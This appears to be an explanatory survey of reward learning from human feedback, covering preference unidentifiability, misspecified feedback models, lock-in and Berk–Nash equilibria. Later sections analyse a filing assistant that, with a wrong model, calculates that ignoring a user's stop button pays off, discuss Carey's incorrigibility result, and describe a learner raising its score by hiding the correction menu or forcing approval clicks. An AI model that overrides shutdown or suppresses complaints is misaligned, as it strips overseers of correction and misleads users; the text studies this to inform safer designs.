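When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this would work for inferring preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives her policy, π. Since reacting to an assistant is also behaviour, the feedback model is part of the planner.

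Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has perfect knowledge of a person's policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, any reward function R fits her behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. They also use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

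To measure simplicity, they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Three strange explanations turn out to be very simple:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

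A program for any pair that fits her behaviour becomes a program for π if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than π. A few extra lines also turn a program for π into a program for any of the strange pairs, so they are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour can be.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. For example, people shown an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, change how much they will pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this claim a conjecture.

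The result about opposites holds without the conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair, the new pair predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more characters to write. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their reverse. Measuring a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

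One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But a designer who chose a language for that purpose would be building the missing assumption into the language.

Another objection is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and the simplest division might also be a strange one, yet simplicity has served physics well. This has some force against the conjecture. But a physicist mainly needs correct predictions, which every compatible pair of laws and initial conditions provides. The learner takes the reward function out of its planner-reward pair and pursues it with its own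 planner, so its choice of pair matters a great deal. The objection also doesn't address the argument about minus signs.

A learner might do better if it could see how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money, in which case she has probably judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. She makes the same call either way, even though the two motives are opposites in this hand. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. They would still have to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

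People can work out what others want, often well enough to agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable wants and behaviour that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. This seems right for the filing assistant. Someone has to rule out the idea that the user praises what she hates, but doing so doesn't require a complete theory of her mind.

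### How close the feedback model has to be

Even if the model has the direction of praise right, it will get some probabilities wrong. The complaint example shows how these errors affect the learner's estimate. In every row, 30% of users are displeased and 10% of those complain. The divergence compares the true complaint rate with the rate the learner's model would predict when given the true 30% level of displeasure.

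| Assumed share of displeased users who complain | Divergence | Inferred displeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.08 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 12% | 0.0005 | 25% |
| 10% | 0 | 30% |

The estimate improves as the model does. But a divergence of only 0.01 is enough to halve the estimate, because the learner relies entirely on complaints, which are rare. A model can predict most users' behaviour very well and still be wrong about complaints.

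Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for general limits on such errors. They studied learners that watch a person do a task and infer the reward parameters that make her actions most probable. They measured the error in the learner's model of the person by its divergence from her true behaviour, and the error in the inferred parameters by their squared distance from the true ones.

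The first result is that a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when its model of their behaviour is nearly correct. For any assumed model, any recorded set of actions that can vary continuously (such as steering angles), and any margin of error, however small, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the learner's estimate of that person's reward would be more than half the largest value possible.

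Suppose users rate filings on a slider with a million positions, and the learner assumes that every position is equally likely, whatever the user wants. In fact, a user who wants contracts under "Sales" chooses one particular position once in 1,000 ratings instead of once in a million. The divergence between the actual and assumed distributions is only 0.006, roughly that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. But if the learner's only rating falls on that position, it should favour "Sales" by about 1,000 to 1, and its assumption prevents it from learning anything from the rating.

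This takes an odd coincidence, because the user's quirk has to fall exactly where the learner happens to have data. Hong and colleagues make the same point about their proof and consider such cases unlikely in practice. Their second result rules them out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make her choose vanilla. When both the true behaviour and the assumed model meet the condition:

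expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c is a positive number that measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward, and the average is over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the bound on the typical error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The bound doesn't depend on the amount of data, so tightening it requires a better model rather than more demonstrations.

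Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary human biases cause the kind of severe failure in their first result. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they went. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, they simulated players who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning. In each case, a small error in the model of the human led to only a small error in the inferred reward.

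The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in increasing amounts of the imitation. As they did, the inferred position of the landing pad came closer to the true one.

This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the behaviour they were moving towards. A designer improving a feedback model usually doesn't know the target, and might correct one bias while making another worse. Combining ten players into one imitation also hides differences between them. The theory assumes that the data would identify the right reward if the model were correct, so it doesn't address the problem of opposite explanations.

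A learned reward that is only slightly wrong can still lead to bad behaviour. Hong and colleagues note that some environments can amplify a slight disagreement between the inferred and true rewards. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* reports that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible in many, perhaps most, reasonable settings.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

A learner can know how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options she had. Suppose the filing assistant is trying to learn whether its user wants contracts to be easy or hard to find. If she wants them easy to find, the values of "Legal", "Clients", "Archive" and "Delete" are 2, 1, 0 and −2. If she wants them hard to find, the signs reverse. On her phone she can only choose "Archive" or "Delete", and she chooses "Archive". The table uses the choice formula with β = 1 and a starting belief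 of 50% in each possibility.

| Options the assistant thinks she had | Belief that she wants contracts easy to find |
|---|---|
| Archive, Delete (correct) | 88% |
| Legal, Clients, Archive, Delete | 44% |
| Legal, Clients, Archive | 12% |

If the assistant assumes the correct options, it infers that she avoided the worst one. If it wrongly assumes that the two good folders were also available, it becomes unsure, because she seems to have passed them over. If it also leaves out "Delete", "Archive" looks like the worst option, and the assistant concludes that she wants contracts to be hard to find. If she made the same choice on her phone every day, it would become almost certain of this.

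Freedman and colleagues found similar mistakes in their simulations. They tested five kinds of error, with 24 pairs of real and assumed option sets for each. Loss here means how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right option set, so a negative loss means the error helped.

| Error in the assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
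| Some added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

The largest loss in the last row was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above and 1.2 in the third row. A few extreme cases therefore account for much of the mean, and 24 trials are too few to estimate it precisely. In one illustration, a person had only two routes, both bad and both through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

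The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns any harm into an equal benefit. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. A mistaken assumption can help because even a correct inference from one choice may lead the robot to a poor decision, and the mistake sometimes leads it to a better one by chance.

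Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which fits the filing example. Extra options tended to make the robot underconfident, while missing ones tended to make it overconfident. But assuming extra options isn't always safe. In a fifth grid world, they simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because she took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, so it learned the wrong reward and lost 0.67.

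Most of the option sets were chosen at random, so the averages don't show how often real people cause each error. The robot can at least detect one kind of mistake immediately. If the person does something that wasn't on the robot's list of options, the list must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

### Relying on the default model

Designers who don't know a person's biases often use the choice formula with some fixed β and treat her departures from good choices as random noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this default on simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and a strong dislike of losses. Some tests used 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions.

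Chan and colleagues scored the learner by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. A learner that ignores the person's behaviour gives each of the 64 possibilities a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.2. If it studies her behaviour and ends up giving the truth a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9, which is worse than if it had ignored her. They found that the default could do worse than the prior when the person had a systematic bias.

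This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, because a small error in the model is different from leaving out a bias altogether. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, while a bias pushes choices in the same direction each time. If a short-sighted person keeps choosing a small reward nearby, the default learner takes each choice as further evidence that she doesn't care about the large one further away.

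In many cases, Chan and colleagues' learner did much better than the default if it assumed the right kind of bias, even when it got the strength wrong. It also beat the default with the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness. For a feedback model, this suggests that allowing for the possibility that users complain too rarely may matter more than knowing the exact rate. But the rate still matters, since assuming 20% instead of 10% in the complaint example halved the estimate.

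They also found that a biased person can be more informative than a perfectly rational one if the learner models her correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching her removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty (0.004 out of 1.39 on a logarithmic scale). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, depending on how much she valued speed, and watching her removed half the uncertainty (0.70).

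All of these people were simulated, and the researchers knew which bias each one had. With a real person, they would first have to identify the bias, and the person's behaviour alone may be consistent with several biases.

### When people misunderstand how the system works

A person may also react to a danger that doesn't exist. Suppose the filing assistant's user believes that clients can open the "Sales" folder, when only her colleagues can. She moves every contract out of it. The assistant concludes that she doesn't want contracts under "Sales", and each new override makes it more certain. But she wants to keep contracts private, and "Sales" may be the best place for them.

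In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help plan routes for a cartoon elf who had to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. A short route ran along the edge, and a longer one kept away from it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to maps that looked grassy or icy, then told a random half that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery. The goal stayed the same, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

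Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip near the edge, then gave feedback in three games. In one, they chose between two routes. In another, they corrected a route by dragging points on it. In the third, they placed obstacles that blocked the elf's planned route and forced it to plan a new one. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery or stable ground.

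| Effect of saying the ground was stable, in standard deviations | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining change in feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

A negative change in feedback means a shift towards routes that suit stable ground. The instructions moved people's feedback by about one standard deviation. Perceived risk accounted for more than half of this change on the grassy maps and a third on the icy ones, and the 95% intervals for both effects excluded zero. Some of the remaining change may come from beliefs that a single question about slipping didn't capture. People may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground without recommending a route.

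The experiment is good evidence that false beliefs can change feedback while the goal stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how much they change it in ordinary use, because the instructions were blunt and the grid was simple. Shaheen and colleagues also didn't train a learner on the feedback, so they didn't measure how large the learner's errors would have been.

They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. This doesn't prove the effects were equal, but it suggests that replacing comparisons with corrections or an off switch wouldn't remove the problem, because the person would bring the same false belief to each. Letting people watch the elf might help, because they could see whether it slipped. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let it walk near the edge, and so never see that the ground there is safe.

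## How acting on a wrong interpretation removes the evidence against it

Once a learner chooses its own actions, its beliefs determine which actions people get to react to, so a wrong belief can cut the learner off from the evidence against it. For example, an assistant that is sure that contracts belong in "Legal" puts every contract there and never finds out how the user would react to "Sales". *Lock-in* is the state in which a mistaken preference persists because the learner misreads, or no longer receives, the evidence against it.

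### Two folders and a misread silence

A small illustrative calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an assistant can file contracts under "Legal" or "Sales", and "Sales" is right. The user rewards good filings and ignores bad ones (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9, with an error rate ε of 0.05). The assistant assumes the opposite, that she punishes bad filings and ignores good ones (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1).

| Reaction | How often after "Legal" (wrong) | How often after "Sales" (right) | What the assistant multiplies the odds of the chosen folder by |
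|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4.5% | 85.5% | 19 |
| Punishment | 9.5% | 0.5% | 1/19 |
| Silence | 86% | 14% | 6.1 |

To average over these reactions, it helps to use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because updates then add up instead of multiplying. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a belief of 50%, 2.2 to 90% and 4.6 to 99%. A reward adds 2.944 to the log-odds, a punishment subtracts 2.944 and a silence adds 1.815. The average change in the log-odds of the chosen folder is therefore:

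after "Legal": 0.045 × 2.944 − 0.095 × 2.944 + 0.86 × 1.815 = 1.41

after "Sales": 0.855 × 2.944 − 0.005 × 2.944 + 0.14 × 1.815 = 2.76

Both numbers are positive, so the assistant tends to grow more confident in whichever folder it uses, but its confidence in "Sales" grows faster. Evidence for one of the two folders is evidence against the other, so an assistant that alternates between them moves towards "Sales" by about 1.3 for each pair of filings. Starting from 50%, it would typically be more than 99% sure of "Sales" after eight filings, despite its wrong assumption about the user.

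An assistant that always uses its current favourite never makes that comparison. Suppose it starts with "Legal". If the user punishes the first filing, it switches to "Sales". If she is silent, its confidence in "Legal" rises to 86%, but a punishment for the second filing would still make it switch. After two silences its confidence is 97%, and one punishment no longer makes it switch. About 80% of the assistants that start with "Legal" stay there for good. If the first choice is a coin toss, that is about 40% of all assistants.

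An occasional experiment may not help either. If the assistant files a share q of its contracts under "Sales", its belief in "Sales" rises on average only when

q × 2.76 > (1 − q) × 1.41

which requires q to be above 34%. An assistant that tries "Sales" with one contract in ten will usually get a reward for it, but the nine silences that go with "Legal" count for more.

Filing in the wrong folder also hides the assistant's mistake about the user, because its model of her predicts her feedback best there. While it believes "Legal" is correct and files there, it expects silence 86% of the time, a reward 9.5% of the time and a punishment 4.5% of the time. The true figures are 86%, 4.5% and 9.5%. In 100 filings, the only sign of its mistake would be about ten punishments instead of the expected five, and about five rewards instead of ten. If it believed "Sales" was correct and filed there, it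 would expect the same mix but get a reward for 85.5% of filings, and any routine check of its predictions would show that it had misunderstood her.

### When silence counts against the action

Now reverse both roles. The user only punishes, while the assistant assumes that she only rewards and takes her silence for disapproval. On average, a filing under "Sales" now lowers the log-odds of "Sales" by 1.41, and a filing under "Legal" lowers the log-odds of "Legal" by 2.76. The assistant loses confidence in whatever it does, so it keeps switching. It leaves "Legal" sooner than it leaves "Sales", and over time the two losses have to balance:

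q × 1.41 = (1 − q) × 2.76

This gives q = 66%. The assistant chooses the right folder about two-thirds of the time and never settles on it.

The two mistakes lead to similar average accuracy. About 60% of assistants that take silence for approval end up filing correctly and 40% end up filing wrongly, so around 60% of all contracts go to the right folder in the long run, compared with 66% for restless assistants. But every user of a restless assistant sees contracts scattered across two folders, and her reactions keep contradicting what the assistant expects. When assistants take silence for approval, most users have their contracts filed correctly, while a large minority have theirs filed in the wrong folder almost every time, with few reactions that would alert anyone.

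Which error a designer should risk therefore depends on how much harm instability would do. A filing assistant that keeps changing its behaviour is a nuisance that somebody will soon report, but a robot that does so in an operating theatre could be much worse than one that sticks to a mediocre routine. The asymmetry between the errors also depends on the assistant always choosing the folder it currently rates highest. If it alternated strictly between the folders, it would learn the right answer at the same speed under either mistake.

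### The same mismatch in a grid world

Loftin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a simulated trainer. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to work out from feedback alone which of 48 cells was the goal and which of two types of obstacle, if any, it should avoid. That made 192 possible policies. The trainer followed one of three fixed strategies, with the same values of μ+, μ− and ε as in the folder example, and the learner assumed one of the same three. The researchers counted the steps until the learner ranked the intended policy as the most likely.

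The table sets their results for a reward-focused trainer beside the average changes in log-odds from the folder example.

| What the learner assumes about a reward-focused trainer | Folder example: after a wrong action | Folder example: after a right action | Grid world: steps to identify the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused (correct) | −1.71 | +2.25 | 65 |
| Balanced (silence means nothing) | −0.15 | +2.50 | 153 |
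| Punishment-focused (opposite) | +1.41 | +2.76 | Failed in most runs |

The results match the calculation. A learner that ignores silence moves away from a wrong action, but slowly, because the trainer rarely punishes. A learner with the opposite assumption moves towards that action. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±24 steps for the correct assumption and ±28 for the balanced one, so the difference between the two results is clear.

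With a punishment-focused trainer, the learner took 51 steps under the correct assumption and 191 under the balanced one, and it again failed in most runs under the opposite one. A wrong assumption did less damage with a balanced trainer, because this trainer commented on nearly everything and left few silences to misread. The learner needed about 66 steps instead of 47, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

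Whether these failures were lock-in depends on how the learner chose its moves, which Loftin and colleagues don't specify for the grid world. Their general algorithm is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action it considers most likely to be right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues also write in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that they wanted their algorithms to take as few exploratory actions as possible. The feedback counts also suggest that the grid-world learner was probably greedy, or close to it. With the correct assumption, it received about 51 explicit reactions in 65 steps. A reward-focused trainer reacts to 86% of right moves and 14% of wrong ones, so roughly nine moves in ten must have been right, far more than random movement would produce. In the researchers' other simulations, with one-step tasks, the learners did act at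 random, so those tests provide no evidence about lock-in.

The grid-world measure also doesn't distinguish a learner that sticks to the wrong goal from one that keeps switching goals, since both fail to identify the policy. The folder example suggests that the reward-focused trainer would produce the first failure and the punishment-focused trainer the second, but the published figures can't confirm this. Unlike real trainers, the simulated ones never changed their strategy or gave up.

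### Beliefs that their own consequences confirm

Economists have studied the general problem for decades, mostly with firms and workers in place of robots. Berk's result, that beliefs settle on whatever fits the data best, takes the data as given. When a learner acts, the data depend on its actions, and its actions depend on its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this loop. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner takes action a. The learner is in a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if two conditions hold:

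- Every action that it keeps taking is the best one according to its beliefs.
- It believes only in hypotheses with the smallest average divergence from the truth, given the actions it takes.

The average divergence of a hypothesis θ (theta) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each action, weighted by how often the learner takes it:

sum over all actions a of σ(a) × D(true reactions to a ‖ reactions to a that θ predicts)

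For an assistant that takes silence for approval and files everything under "Legal", the false hypothesis "Legal is right" has a divergence of 0.04, and the true hypothesis "Sales is right" has a divergence of 1.45. The false hypothesis fits better and recommends "Legal", so the assistant keeps filing there. Always filing under "Legal" is therefore an equilibrium, and so is always filing under "Sales". Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove that, under some technical conditions, if a single learner settles on one action, that action must be an equilibrium of this sort. The theorem doesn't identify which equilibrium the learner will reach. In the folder example, that depends on the first few reactions.

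Economists use the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which people are right about everything they observe and wrong only about what would happen if they acted differently. A diner who never tries the restaurant next door may be in one. Such a diner only lacks experience, whereas the stuck assistant also misreads the reactions it does get. One good look at the alternative might not be enough to correct it, as the 34% threshold showed.

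The learner's error can be about something other than the action. In an example from the 2026 chapter, a worker's average output is (ability + effort) × return, where the return measures how much each unit of ability or effort produces. He overestimates his ability and tries to learn the return. Suppose his ability is 1 but he thinks it is 2, the true return is 2, and he wants to maximize his output minus half the square of his effort. If he starts at the best effort, which is 2, his average output is 6. He expected 8, so he concludes that the return is only 1.5 and cuts his effort to 1.5. From his new output he infers a return of about 1.43, and he cuts his effort again. He ends up at about 1.41, where his average output matches his expectations. All his data are accurate, and each adjustment is sensible given what he believes. He never questions his estimate of his own ability because it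 is fixed in his model, just as the user's feedback strategy is fixed in the assistant's model.

A learner with a wrong model may also keep switching between actions without ever settling on one. The title of Nyarko (1991), *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, refers to this possibility. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. He believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the true line is not among those he considers possible. When he charges 2, the line that fits best predicts a revenue of 100 at the higher price, so he raises it. When he charges 10, the lines that fit best predict between 54 and 60 at the lower price, so he goes back. In the only equilibrium, he charges 10 once in every 36 periods. The restless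 filing assistant also switches back and forth, with its equilibrium at 66% "Sales".

In Esponda and Pouzo's analysis, a learner that cares about future payoffs has a reason to experiment, but it still ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its behaviour settles down and the hypotheses that fit equally well agree about the results of the actions it takes. By then it expects to learn nothing more, so it has no reason to experiment. A designer can force it to, but has to know how much experimentation is enough. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the framework to problems where an action also changes the situation the learner faces next, as a robot's move does.

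All of this theory concerns learners that never test whether their model is wrong. It fits a learner with one fixed feedback model well, but doesn't cover one that maintains several and compares them.

### People stop correcting a learner that doesn't respond

The user in the folder example never changes her habits. A real user notices whether her reactions have any effect, and a confident learner gives her little reason to keep reacting.

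Suppose a filing assistant is 90% sure that it should file a user's documents under "Legal", but it is wrong. It assumes that she corrects half of all wrong filings and 5% of right ones. Each filing she leaves uncorrected therefore multiplies the odds that "Legal" is right by 1.9 (0.95/0.5), and each correction divides them by 10. At first she does correct half of the wrong filings, but each time the assistant ignores a correction and uses "Legal" again, she becomes half as likely to correct the next filing. The table follows this user and one who keeps correcting half of the wrong filings, with corrections arriving at their average intervals.

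| After this many corrections | Belief in "Legal" if she keeps correcting half | Belief in "Legal" if she loses patience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% (2 filings) | 63% (2 filings) |
| 2 | 25% (4 filings) | 54% (6 filings) |
| 3 | The assistant has switched | 91% (14 filings) |
| 4 | The assistant has switched | over 99.9% (30 filings) |

The assistant learns the patient user's preference after four filings. It nearly learns the impatient user's preference after six, but then moves away from it because it treats her growing silence as agreement. The feedback model was right at the start and became wrong because the assistant kept repeating its mistake, which made her less likely to object.

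Real people do give up like this, as one chatbot user in Sharma and colleagues' study did, though the evidence doesn't show how often. Loftin and colleagues told their volunteers to end a session when the dog had learned the task well enough or seemed unable to learn more. With the two algorithms that treat feedback as a number, more than 80% of sessions ended before the dog had ever learned the complete task. Some volunteers must have stopped because they thought the dog was good enough and others because they thought it was hopeless, but the data don't separate the two groups. Of the 126 people in the first volunteer study, 55 never finished training a single dog, though people abandon online studies for many reasons.

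Some evidence suggests, however, that mistakes prompt corrections, at least for a while. Loftin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Knox and colleagues in which people gave less feedback over time but more when the learner made mistakes. The two findings are compatible if people respond to a new mistake but tire of correcting the same one repeatedly. Neither study tested this directly.

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge an action partly by how the learner usually behaves. People may therefore also lower their standards for a learner stuck in a bad habit, praising results they would criticize in a competent learner. If the learner takes this praise to mean that the results were good, it has even less reason to improve.

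### A confident learner gives overrides less weight

An override may not protect the user from an assistant that misinterprets her silences. She can try to stop it, but a learner that treats the override as one more piece of evidence may decide that she is mistaken.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known argument that this needn't happen. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is what the person wants and −10 if it isn't, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 70% sure of the action, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If it waits, and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot does better by letting her decide because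 she knows what she wants and the robot is uncertain about it.

The argument weakens when she can make mistakes. Let p be the robot's confidence in the action and e the probability that she makes the wrong decision. Then:

value of acting at once = 20p − 10

value of letting her decide = 10 × (p − e)

Letting her decide beats acting at once only if e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Uncertainty supports deference, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, but the learner becomes less uncertain as it learns, and what it learns can be false.

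The filing assistant that takes silence for approval shows how quickly this can happen. After two silences, it gives "Legal" a 97.4% chance of being right, which leaves a 2.6% chance of error. If it assumes that the user errs 5% of the time, it now rates its own judgment as more reliable than hers. When she presses stop, the odds it gives "Legal" fall from 38:1 to 2:1, so "Legal" is still the more likely answer. By its calculation, ignoring the stop button yields 0.24 more on average than obeying it. Since "Legal" is in fact wrong, ignoring her loses 9.5. Once it has ignored a few of her overrides, she may stop trying to correct it.

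In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that takes orders from an imperfect person and tries to infer what she wants. They show that a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that carries out every order, because it can recognise some orders as slips. If someone who has sent every contract to "Sales" for a year sends one to "Recipes", she probably clicked on the wrong line. But the advantage shrinks when the robot has a wrong model of how rational the person is or what she cares about. They look at ways for a robot to detect errors in its model, and suggest that it should decide intelligently when to obey while erring on the side of obedience.

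Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* extends the objection. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal setting in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. Carey constructs cases in which programmers make an error in the set of reward functions the robot considers, and the error removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot still receives the command, but under its faulty model the command provides no information that would change its plans. He argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions than the whole model being right, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of achieving this.

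These cases show that a wrong model can keep a learner from deferring to the user, but not that it usually will. Carey's argument is still persuasive for the stop button. An override is most valuable when the learner's model is wrong, so the rule for obeying overrides shouldn't depend on that model. Under such a rule, the assistant will sometimes stop when the user pressed the button by accident, but this does little harm when the assistant is only filing documents. The assistant does need a feedback model to learn from the override afterwards.

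### When the learner can influence what it learns

In the examples so far, the learner distorted its evidence by accident, but a learner could also gain by doing so on purpose. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

Suppose an office wants its contracts sorted by date or by client, and the designer tells the assistant to use whichever scheme the first manager it asks prefers. The assistant would score 10 for sorting by date, which is easy, and 6 for sorting by client, which is harder. It already knows that Ana will say "date" and Ben will say "client". If it chose a manager by tossing a coin, it would score 8 on average, but if it asks Ana, it scores 10. An assistant that maximises its score therefore asks Ana, although it learns nothing from her answer.

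Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Roughly, the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, has to be the same whatever the agent does. The process in the example is riggable because asking Ana leads to "date" every time. They call a process *uninfluenceable* if learning the reward function means discovering facts about the world. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the agent considers a rich enough set of possible worlds. An agent whose process lacks these properties may refuse to learn, or may choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it considers possible.

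Default approval can create an incentive to prevent complaints. If an assistant earns a point for every filing that draws no complaint, it can raise its score by filing at night, sending fewer notifications, or making the correction menu harder to find, none of which makes anyone more content. It can find these strategies just by searching for high scores, without any notion of deception.

One objection is that a proper Bayesian learner has no motive to rig the evidence. It treats the user's wishes as a fact settled before it acted, and uses a feedback model to infer them. By its own calculation, the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief, so it can't expect an experiment to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses. If it knows that hiding the menu prevents complaints, it also knows that the resulting silence isn't evidence about what the user wants. On this view,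 a learner would deliberately rig the evidence only if its designer had replaced inference with a scoring rule or let the learner's actions determine what counts as the user's wishes.

The objection is right about motives. The assistant that took silence for approval wasn't manipulating anyone, because it didn't expect its confidence in "Legal" to rise. But a wrong feedback model can produce much the same behaviour without the motive. Suppose a pop-up blocks the user's screen until she clicks "I'm happy with this". An assistant that assumes people click the button only when they are happy will conclude that she prefers filings that come with the pop-up, and will show it more often. It is trying to please her, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with its goals. Its error is in the likelihood ratio it gives to a click she couldn't avoid, which should be 1.

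## Learning the task and the meaning of feedback together

The assistants that got stuck used a fixed interpretation of the user's reactions. A designer can instead have the learner infer what the reactions mean along with the task. The learner then looks for the pair of task and meaning that best explains what it has observed. But the opposite task paired with the opposite meaning can explain the same reactions equally well, so the designer still has to fix something in advance. The methods differ mainly in what they fix, so they fail for different users.

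### Inferring a person's feedback strategy

Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm (inferring strategy-aware Bayesian learning) fixes the meaning of rewards and punishments and the error rate ε. The rates at which the person stays silent after actions she thinks are right (μ+) or wrong (μ−) are unknown, and the algorithm infers both from a record of situations, actions and reactions.

It does this by *expectation–maximisation*, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Starting from a random guess about the right actions, it repeats two steps until the guess stops changing:

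1. Treat the current guess as true, and work out how well each combination of μ+ and μ− fits the record.
2. Use those results to choose again, in each situation, the action that best explains the reactions.

In the second step, each action gets a score:

score = w × (rewards − punishments) + v × silences

The weight w is ln[(1 − ε)/ε], the amount that one reward adds to the log-odds. The weight v is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for silence, averaged over all strategies, with each strategy weighted by how well it fits. A learner that assumes μ+ = μ− sets v to zero. I-SABL infers the sign of v from the record.

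Suppose the filing assistant put ten invoices under "Accounts" and received nine rewards and one silence. It put ten other invoices in wrong folders and received one punishment and nine silences. It also filed four contracts under "Legal" and received four silences. Contracts belong in either "Legal" or "Sales", and the algorithm happens to start with "Legal". We can work through a round by hand using the observed shares of silence as estimates of μ+ and μ−, with ε = 0.05.

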